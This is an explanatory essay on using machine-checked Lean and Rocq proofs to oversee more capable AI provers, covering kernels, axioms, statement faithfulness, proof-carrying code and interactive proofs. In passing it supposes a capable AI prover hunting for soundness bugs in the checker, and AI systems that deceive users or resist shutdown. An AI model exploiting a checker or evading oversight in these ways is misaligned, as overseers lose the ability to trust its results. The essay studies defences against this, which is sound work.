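# Machine-checked proofs as a way for people to oversee far more capable AI systems

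## What a machine-checked proof is and why an overseer might want one

A machine-checked proof is a proof written in a formal language exact enough for a computer program to check every step against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. For decades these tools served a small community that wanted more certainty than ordinary refereeing gives. They now matter to more people because AI systems have begun to produce proofs in bulk, and the check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People may therefore be able to accept results from AI systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.

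When an AI system delivers a result (a theorem, a program, or a design) with an argument that no person can follow, somebody has to decide whether to rely on the result. The overseer is whoever makes that decision, either one person or a body such as a journal or a regulator. The prover is whoever or whatever produced the proof, here usually an AI system more capable than the overseer. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them.

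Mathematicians have long faced a mild form of this problem. No researcher can personally check every result that new work rests on, so they rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". That trust requires an author with a reputation, or at least a referee who can read the argument, and an overseer of an AI prover may have neither. The most extreme case so far is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it was released only as 17 million lines of Lean because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

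Refereeing can fail even when no AI is involved. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls in space is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. The journal published the full proof in 2006 without their complete certification. The referees were experts in Hales's own field, with essentially no capability gap, but there was too much for them to check. Hales started a formal proof largely to bypass the referees. According to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the theorem was correct, but the original proof of one central estimate contained an error, and the formalization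 corrected hundreds of smaller ones.

### The parts of a formal proof

A small example shows what a proof assistant works with. It is lightly adapted from Lean's own website.

```
def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | n+1 => (n + 1) * factorial n

theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  intro n; induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The block that begins with `def` defines `factorial` for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any later number is that number times the factorial of the number before it. The factorial of 4 is therefore 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24.

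The theorem comes next. Its statement, between the colon and the `:=`, means "for every n, the factorial of n is greater than zero". Everything after `:=` is the proof. The command `intro n` takes an arbitrary number n, and `induction n` splits the proof into two parts, showing that the claim holds for 0 and showing that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. Lean then applies `grind`, a general search procedure, to both parts.

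A theorem's meaning depends on the definitions it uses as well as the line that states it. Suppose someone edits the definition of factorial so that the factorial of every number is 1. The theorem line does not change and the proof is still valid, but the result is now a trivial fact about the number 1 under a misleading name. A formal statement therefore has to include the definitions it uses along with the sentence proved. It is faithful if it means what the people relying on it intended, and nobody can judge that without reading the definitions.

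Serious theorems depend on thousands of definitions, and a library saves people from writing them again for each theorem. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Human experts review additions to the library, so an overseer who sees a Mathlib definition in a theorem's statement has some reason to think it is the right one.

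A proof assistant also relies on axioms, which it accepts without proof. Roughly, Lean's three standard axioms are that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any collection known not to be empty, and that things linked by a relation become equal when grouped by it. Anyone can declare another axiom in a single line, and one bad axiom makes every proof that depends on it unreliable. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, demonstrates this by declaring a false statement as an axiom and using it on the next line to prove that 2 = 5. Lean raises no error. Readers can protect themselves with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it uses indirectly through other theorems. The list also reveals unfinished work, because a prover can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and this appears as an axiom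 called `sorryAx`.

The last part is the kernel, the small program that does the checking. The three commands in the factorial proof are closer to instructions for finding an argument than to an argument. Running them produces a fully explicit proof in a much simpler language, which the kernel checks step by step. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, concludes that nobody needs to trust the search procedures. If `grind` has a bug, it may fail to find a proof, or it may produce something that the kernel rejects. The same is true if a language model does the searching.

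A checked proof still relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. This includes the logic, the kernel's code, the computer that runs it, and somebody's reading of the formal statement. But a kernel can be small enough for people to inspect closely. The kernel of HOL Light, the proof assistant Hales's group used for most of the Kepler work, is a few hundred lines long, with ten basic rules of inference and three mathematical axioms.

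### Who does what

The prover can search for a proof by any method, and the kernel checks the result. People decide what they want proved and read the formal statement to see whether it matches. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), an essay that presents formal proof as a method of overseeing AI, recommends the same division between machine and human checking.

Machine-checked proofs are attractive because the statement to be proved is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is that for any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. That statement takes one line in English or in Lean, while the proof fills hundreds of journal pages or millions of lines of Lean. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), the programmer Adam Langley argues that once the statement is right, only the proof's existence matters. But Langley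 also notes that engineers have to repair a proof about a program whenever the program changes, so the proof's structure can still matter to them, and that a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

Reading the statement is less work than reading the proof, but it is real work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, offers this attempt at Fermat's theorem:

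```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof and the failure would send people back to the statement. A true statement that differs from the intended one is dangerous because the kernel can accept its proof, leaving the overseer with a guarantee of something nobody asked for. Miranda considers that worse than having no proof. In its chapter on validating proofs, Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and every check it describes assumes that the meaning has already been settled.

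The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth having. In the Simons Foundation article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives the example that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. An overseer has to pick a statement that, if true, would justify the decision at hand.

### From work-years to days

Until recently, the main objection to machine-checked proofs was the labour they required. A large international group finished the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, and it came to about half a million lines. The team behind seL4, an operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and building the system, as Langley notes, and ended up with more than 20 lines of proof for each line of program. Because formal proofs took so much work, an overseer could ask for one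 only in rare cases.

Autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, changed this. The clearest before-and-after comparison is again sphere packing, this time in higher dimensions. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in dimension 8 in 2016, and soon afterwards solved dimension 24 with collaborators. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began a project to formalize the 8-dimensional proof in Lean, described in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026). Nearly two years in, the team thought it needed another six months. Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., finished the proof in five days, according to the company's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. A co-founder told Scientific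 American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, that the company gave Gauss only the published paper for this case and that it produced around 120,000 lines of Lean.

Comparing two weeks with 20 work-years somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. Gauss could build on definitions and lemmas that the human team had spent two years writing, and it worked from mathematics that experts had already digested. Hales was formalizing a proof whose review had not been completed, and he rewrote most of it along the way. Still, these differences can't plausibly account for a gap that large, and a later result removed much of the doubt. In July 2025, overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a beginner's introduction to Lean, used Fermat's Last Theorem as its example of a formalization that would take many years. At that point `#print axioms` still listed `sorryAx`, which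 meant the proof was unfinished. Buzzard, who led that effort, had a grant of £1 million over five years. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete formal proof that one of its internal models had written in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's post on being overtaken, gives the proof's length as over 13.4 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

Buzzard also remarks that the result told mathematicians almost nothing about Fermat's theorem, which almost nobody doubted, so it demonstrated capacity more than it tested oversight. A test of oversight also requires a new theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that within weeks, three of the papers without Lean code were retracted over a sign error. Three is a small number, and the papers with code are not necessarily all correct, since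 the code does not always cover a paper's main result. But the retractions show what kind of mistake gets through when people have hundreds of AI-written arguments to read and no machine check on them.

People outside large laboratories can now produce formal proofs too. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Some of the top Lean experts are uneasy about the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new ability but expect lasting damage if the rush to formalize everything goes badly.

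### How far could this go?

If proofs now take little effort to produce, the question for an overseer is what they can prove. The strong form of that question is whether this method works however large the capability gap becomes. Some people think it could, because the kernel applies the same rules to a proof from a student as to one from a system far more capable than any human.

Some people, including the physicist Max Tegmark and, with some hesitation about limits, Miranda, think machine-checked proofs can work for oversight however large the gap in capability between people and the AI. They hold that people can in principle express most of what they care about in mathematical terms, so oversight comes down to asking the right question. A more guarded view is that the method works at any gap but only for what people can specify, because a bug survives the proof if the specification is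 subtly wrong or incomplete, as Tan (2026) observes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Sceptics such as Andrew Dickson think the method does not work for most of what matters, because the outcomes people fear from powerful AI involve the physical world and human behaviour, and nobody has a formal description of those accurate enough to prove things from.

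The disagreement is about which claims have a faithful formal statement, and has little to do with kernels. Whether a claim has one depends heavily on its subject.

Mathematics is the easiest case for machine-checked proofs. A theorem is about objects that definitions create, so if its formal statement matches the intended claim and the proof is correct, no observation can overturn it.

For software, the formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what a program must do. It might require that the program never reads memory it isn't allowed to read, or that it always stops within a certain number of steps. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only a sample. But the proof applies to the program as the formal language describes it, and the overseer cares about what the program does on a real machine.

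Proving a claim about a physical or social system also requires a world model, which is a formal description of the relevant part of the world. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a given load if its steel obeys certain equations, but only measurement can show whether the steel does obey them. A proof that a vaccination plan will stop an epidemic also depends on assumptions that must be checked against observation, including assumptions about how people behave.

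Finally, some claims are about AI systems themselves. An AI system is a program, so in principle we can state facts about its computations as exactly as we can for any other program. But an overseer usually wants to know whether the system will deceive its users or resist being switched off. Deception has no agreed formal definition, and whether a system deceives anyone depends on the people it deals with as much as on its code.

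## Why a weak checker can check a much stronger prover

A small kernel can check the work of a far more capable prover because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

Suppose we want to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The obvious method is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. A good mathematician might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7² and get (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) without searching, but the check is the same multiplication. A wrong answer such as 81 × 99, which is 8019, fails the check no matter who offers it.

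The gap between finding factors and checking them grows with larger numbers. Factoring the product of two 300-digit primes by trial division would take longer than the age of the universe, while a laptop can multiply the two primes in well under a second. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares the search for a program and its proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, because the needle is hard to find but easy to recognise. He says 300 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker.

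Some claims have no answer of this kind to show. The number 8053 is prime, so it has no pair of factors to show, and checking directly that it is prime means ruling out every possible factor. Claims about infinitely many cases are harder still. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) sorts claims by this difference. A Σ₁ claim is that something exists which passes a mechanical check, so one example settles it. A Π₁ claim is that everything passes, as in "this program never deletes a file, whatever its input", and settling that takes a proof, because no finite list of passed tests is enough. But "this claim has a proof" is itself a Σ₁ claim, and the proof is the example that settles it. Someone with a formal proof about infinitely many cases can therefore hand it over for checking, just like the factors of 8051.

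### What the kernel does with a proof

In Lean every expression has a type. The number 83 has the type `Nat`, for natural number. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression that has the statement as its type. A proof of "p implies q", written p → q, is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To check a proof, the kernel works out its type and compares it with the stated theorem.

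```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (f : p → q) (g : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun h => g (f h)

theorem product : 83 * 97 = 8051 := rfl
```

The theorem `chain` is that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Here f is a given proof that p implies q, and g is a given proof that q implies r. The proof is the function `fun h => g (f h)`, which takes a proof h of p, applies f to it, and applies g to the result. The kernel handles it with rules that *Type Inference*, a chapter of the guide for people writing their own checkers, sets out one by one:

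1. The expression is a function of h, so the kernel creates a variable h of type p and moves on to the body, `g (f h)`.
2. To find the type of `f h`, it looks up the type of f, which is p → q, and the type of h, which is p. The function needs a p and gets one, so `f h` has type q.
3. The type of g is q → r, and its argument has type q. These fit, so the body has type r.
4. The whole function takes a p and returns an r, so its type is p → r.
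5. The stated theorem is also p → r, and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the prover had written `f (g h)` instead, the kernel would have stopped with an error, because g takes an argument of type q and h has type p.

Carneiro's (2025) slides on Lean's logic give the general rule behind steps 2 and 3. If e₁ has type ∀x : α. β and e₂ has type α, then e₁ e₂ has type β with e₂ in place of x. The arrow p → q is the simple case in which x does not appear in β. There are about ten kinds of expression, each with its own rule. When a proof uses an earlier theorem, the kernel has already checked that theorem and only looks up its statement. So checking a proof of millions of lines takes a long series of small checks, none of which requires understanding the whole argument.

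The proof of `product` is the single word `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself. The two sides look different here, so the kernel multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8051. *Notes on Lean* explains that whether `rfl` works depends entirely on the kernel's test of equality. Kernels usually do such arithmetic with a large-number library, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that this library is then part of the trusted base.

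The kernel checks a proof using only the expression, the statement, and the definitions and theorems it has already checked, so the prover's intelligence is not an input. A more capable prover can submit different expressions, but the kernel applies the same rules to them. Kang and Kim prove a general version of this, which they call Proposer Independence: if a candidate passes the check, the answer "yes" is correct whatever method produced the candidate. This assumes that the checker applies its rules correctly. A very capable prover might look for a soundness bug in the checker, which is one reason to run independent checkers such as the one in *Lean4Lean* (2024).

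### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists used this asymmetry in the 1990s to guard against untrusted software. Operating systems let applications install packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Filters run inside the operating system for speed, so one stray memory access could crash the machine or expose other users' data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had each filter come with a proof that it was safe. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described the method in more detail.

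The user who will run the code publishes a safety policy, which lists what a program may do and under what conditions. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy. The user checks the proof once and can then run the program as often as needed.

A fixed procedure works backwards through the program's instructions and builds a logical formula. If that formula has a proof, the program never breaks the policy. The producer runs the procedure to learn what to prove. The user runs it again on the code they received, so a proof about some other program is no use.

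In one of Necula and Lee's examples, a program receives the address of a table entry that consists of a tag and a data word. The policy lets the program read both, but write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes the data word. The formula to be proved is then "the tag is readable, and if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable", which follows directly from the policy. If someone deletes the test of the tag, the formula requires the data word to be writable in every case. The policy does not guarantee that, so the old proof fails. Necula notes that any tampering that gets past the check is harmless, since the altered program must also be safe.

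Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further safety checks, about ten times as fast as equivalents written for the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The safety policy mostly concerned memory, so a filter that picked out the wrong packets would still have passed.

Necula and Lee saw generating proofs as the main practical difficulty, and the producer does that work. The scheme suits AI well because it needs a capable producer and requires little of the user. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that people require even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend.

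### The objection from undecidability

Computability theory seems to rule out any general check on what programs will do. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Suppose a program D could. Then someone could write a program P that runs D on P's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts, so D would be wrong about P.

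*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses the undecidability of the halting problem to argue that containing a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. For any program T, the paper describes a longer program that runs T in isolation and then harms people. The longer program is harmful exactly when T halts, so a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem.

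Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses the same trick of running T first and then behaving like a program that has the property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use the theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning roughly that its outputs meet a given standard.

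These theorems are correct, but they concern a test that must give the right answer for every program, which an overseer does not need. The overseer can accept programs that come with a valid proof and refuse all others, including some that are safe. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that developers can build a whole class of provably aligned systems from parts that already have proofs, and they recommend this over testing arbitrary systems afterwards. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checkable set of rules admits every safe program and no unsafe one. The paper also proves that a checkable list is enough for a gatekeeper if it contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse.

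A gatekeeper that refuses unproved programs may turn away harmless ones. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The conjecture, which is still unresolved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, the program never opens the safe. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong with the program, but nobody can currently prove that it never will open the safe, so the gatekeeper has to refuse it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such obstacles are rare unless someone builds a program to create them. A cooperative producer can also avoid many of them. Necula suggests adding checks to the program, such as a test before each array access that the index is within bounds, which makes the safety proof easy.

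Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their argument with the busy beaver problem, and later work on that problem supports the reply. The problem asks how long a simple machine with a given number of states can run before it halts. In 2016 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that the longest run for five states is 47,176,870 steps, written in the proof assistant Coq, now named Rocq. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, without needing a universal test for halting, which does not exist. Methods that each work on a large family of machines settled most cases, and 13 machines needed individual proofs.

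Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification because it works only on highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent system would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as input. The objection about restricted programs is weaker than it looks, since Necula and Lee were proving properties of hand-tuned machine-level code in 1996. The objection about the world is much harder to answer. The theorem assumes an instruction that harms humans, but anyone who wants a proof of harmlessness has to define harm first, and that problem has nothing to do with undecidability.

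### Questioning the prover

A Lean proof is a fixed text, but in an interactive proof the verifier asks the prover randomly chosen questions. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

The theorem IP = PSPACE, from 1992, establishes which problems have answers that a verifier can check by such questioning in a modest amount of time. IP is the class of these problems. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The two classes are the same, so a limited verifier can check answers it could never have worked out.

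The main technique is a way of checking enormous sums, but a tiny sum can show how it works. Let g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy. A dishonest prover claims that the four values of g with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 7, when they actually add up to 6.

- The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. To support the claim of 7, the prover has to send something else, such as 5x + 1.
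- The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 51, and the true one gives 41. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random x almost always separates them.
- The prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 51, and the verifier asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 21y + 10, so the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 31y + 10.
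- The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 227. The verifier works out g(10, 7) directly, gets 157, and rejects the claim.

With two variables, adding up the four values would be quicker. With 50 variables, the sum has more than a million billion terms, but the verifier still needs only 50 rounds of questions and one evaluation of g.

To apply this to a logical claim, the verifier and prover turn the claim into a polynomial in which 1 means true, 0 means false, and "A and B" becomes A × B. The verifier then evaluates the polynomial at numbers like 10 and 7, which mean nothing in the original claim. This is why the claim has to be formal. A lawyer can judge whether a contract clause is acceptable, but cannot say what the judgement would be if "true" were 10. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results need a mathematically defined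 computation and do not carry over to one that relies on human judgement or an outside database.

One response is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In theory this handles the same class of problems and still works when the computation depends on human judgement. But Chen and colleagues object that it assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Their alternative uses a single prover and works when a small share of wrong human answers would not change the conclusion, because the verifier can then check a random sample of those answers instead of all of them. They also cite a proof that no single-prover method can cover every computation that depends on human judgement.

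### Where proofs run out

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system that has mechanical rules and covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Blanchard and colleagues mention a concrete case, a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF's axioms cannot prove this. So nobody, however capable, can settle the busy beaver problem for 748 states within ZF. An overseer could accept another axiom, but would then have to trust that axiom too.

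*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly concludes that no fixed formal system can certify all valid AI behaviour above a certain level of complexity. It recommends that each case carry its own proof. That is sensible for the reasons above, but it doesn't remove the limit, because those proofs also have to be written in some formal system.

Other statements have proofs, but even the shortest is too long to produce. No computable formula can bound the length of the shortest proof in terms of the length of the statement. If one could, a program could decide whether a given statement is provable by trying every text up to that length, and no program can decide that for all statements. A more capable prover will often find shorter proofs than people do, but it cannot go below the minimum length.

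Checking also takes longer as proofs grow. The busy beaver proof first took about 13 hours to check on an ordinary laptop, and later about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The proof is under 40,000 lines long, but line count is a poor guide to checking time because the check includes running the proof's methods on all 181 million machines. Even a one-word proof like `rfl` can start a computation of any length. In practice, an overseer needs a time limit and has to treat a claim as unproven if checking its proof exceeds that limit.

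Cryptographers can compress a long check into a short certificate, and Chen and colleagues note that such certificates are already widely used. But many of them are secure only against provers with too little computing power to break the underlying cryptography, which is an uncomfortable assumption to make about an AI system far more capable than its overseers.

If a prover returns no proof, the overseer can't tell whether the statement is true. It may be false or unprovable, or the prover may have failed to find a proof or withheld one. Kang and Kim show that if no procedure can decide which statements are provable, any search that stops after a set number of attempts will miss infinitely many provable ones. A better prover finds more proofs, but its failures are still not evidence that a statement is false. The overseer can also ask for a proof of the statement's negation, which would settle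 the question.

### Proofs too long to read

Some researchers think machine checking stops helping once nobody can read the proof. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for ways to compare AI models whose answers people can no longer follow. They argue that formal proofs by AI don't solve this problem, because people could have checked an informal version of any proof short enough to inspect, and when nobody can inspect the proof, they still have to rely on the system they are trying to judge.

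A reader can rely on the busy beaver result without reading its tens of thousands of lines of Coq. Blanchard and colleagues put the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses into a separate, commented file of 121 lines, which they say a reader can follow without knowing Coq. Coq's kernel checks the rest. The reader has to trust Coq, but people wrote it long before this proof existed, and it also checks everybody else's proofs. If an AI system wrote a proof of the same theorem, the reader would not need to trust that system at all, however long the proof was.

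Marro and colleagues would be right if the AI system had also written the checker, if it had written definitions that nobody had read, or if the statement itself ran to thousands of lines. They also object that many tasks are hard to formalize and that a specification may be wrong, and no kernel can solve either problem.

For tasks without a formal statement, they propose counting an answer as correct unless a rival model points to a specific error and a judge confirms it. This relies on the same asymmetry, since checking one alleged error is much easier than checking a whole solution. They tested the method on mathematics questions with eight models. Replacing the human judges with models as weak as GPT-3.5 produced almost the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.98. As they acknowledge, the guarantee is weaker than a proof's, because an answer that survives may contain an error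 no critic found.

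## Checking that a formal mathematical statement says what was meant

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions on his Xena blog for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The other three, beginning with whether the code compiles, are about the proof. Lean's kernel can't check whether the two statements match, so somebody has to read the Lean statement.

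Buzzard's example is the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets a, b and c be 0. A reader who compares it with the informal theorem piece by piece will find that `n ≥ 3` matches "n greater than 2", but that nothing matches the word "positive". Lean can confirm that the faulty statement is false:

```
example : ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
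```

Here `h` stands for a supposed proof of the faulty statement. Applying `h` to 0, 0, 0 and 3 gives a proof that 0³ + 0³ differs from 0³. But `norm_num`, a procedure for arithmetic, proves that they are equal, so no such `h` can exist.

Adding the conditions `a > 0` and `b > 0` repairs the statement. It doesn't also need `c > 0`, because if c were 0, the right-hand side would be 0 and the left-hand side would not. A reader comparing the statement with a textbook might still object that this condition is missing, and would have to work out that it makes no difference.

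Now suppose the prover writes `n = 3` in the repaired version instead of `n ≥ 3`. Nobody can refute this statement, because it is a true theorem, known since the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a proof of it under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, and only someone reading the statement would notice the error.

Buzzard thinks that a mathematician who knows Lean can usually answer the first question easily. It gets harder when the statement uses definitions that few people have read.

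### Most of the reading is definitions

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only natural numbers, powers and inequalities. Mathlib defines all three, and many people have read and used the definitions. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization favours problems of this kind. Its organizers want statements that rely mostly on Mathlib, with perhaps a page of extra setup, and they review each one.

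The statement of the Hodge conjecture is much harder to check. The conjecture is an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, and it refers to the cycle class map, which was missing from Mathlib when Buzzard wrote. Someone had submitted a Lean version to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean. The statement alone needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. If an AI system proved it, an overseer would have to read those lines, or trust someone who had, to know what the system had proved.

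The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

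According to Buzzard, by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition can make the theorem false. Suppose the definition of the largest sporadic group, the Monster, accidentally described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list of finite simple groups, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would reject every proof. This check catches only definitions that leave something out. If an entry on the list were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true but nearly worthless, and easy to prove.

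The 5,600 lines are about 2% of what the file imports, and that proportion may be typical. *Why Lean?*, a programmer's notes on formal proof, repeats an estimate that 95% to 99% of proofs need no human review if one trusts Lean's checking and Mathlib. The share depends on how much of the code is definitions. This saves a lot of reading, but a few per cent of a very large project can still be more than anyone will read carefully.

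Moving definitions into Mathlib reduces the burden, because experts review them once and everyone else can reuse them. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) started a discussion among Lean users about how to handle claimed proofs of open problems. In it, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting material that ought to be in Mathlib. He also noted that people need to prove some facts about a definition to be confident that it means what they intended, and may need to prove many more before it is convenient for serious work.

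### Code that proves something else

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is the largest sample for judging how often a paper and its Lean code disagree. It contained 290 theorems with Lean code, and according to Xena, the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some of the code covers only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the release before some of the formalizations were complete.

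One of the 38 accompanies a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that an impressive result, but someone who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would wrongly think Lean had checked the conjecture.

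These 38 are about 13% of the total and are the easiest cases to spot. For the other 250 or so, the code states something that at least resembles the main theorem, and as of mid-November nobody had systematically checked how well it matches. Buzzard had no particular reason to expect failures. But a month earlier, seven formalization experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, had written that many of the papers diverge from their code in subtle or significant ways.

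A referee has little protection against this. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that many people know what a famous conjecture is supposed to mean, so they can agree on a Lean version before anyone proves it. An ordinary lemma in a preprint may be read only by its author and the referee. Chow thinks an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean version of such a lemma matches the one in the preprint, even with a cooperative author, and he suggests setting that problem aside for now.

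Even a famous problem can go wrong before anyone writes Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a million-dollar prize awaits whoever settles whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can always continue smoothly. The official problem lists four alternatives, two of which are that the flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of breakdown. Its code repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives the result as follows: for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions, and a smooth external force acting on the fluid, for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. (In unbounded space the solution must also have bounded energy.)

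The prover therefore gets to choose the force. A breakdown with no force would be a stronger result, since zero is one of the forces the prover may choose. The official wording of the two breakdown alternatives allows a force, so the proof fits it. But Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as apparently eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". A perfect translation of the official problem into Lean would not have helped anyone who cared about the unforced case, because the English wording already allowed a force. An overseer who takes a specification from an official document should first check that the document describes what they want.

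### The same theorem with a different proof

The Navier–Stokes result came with a written proof and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they use different arguments in places.

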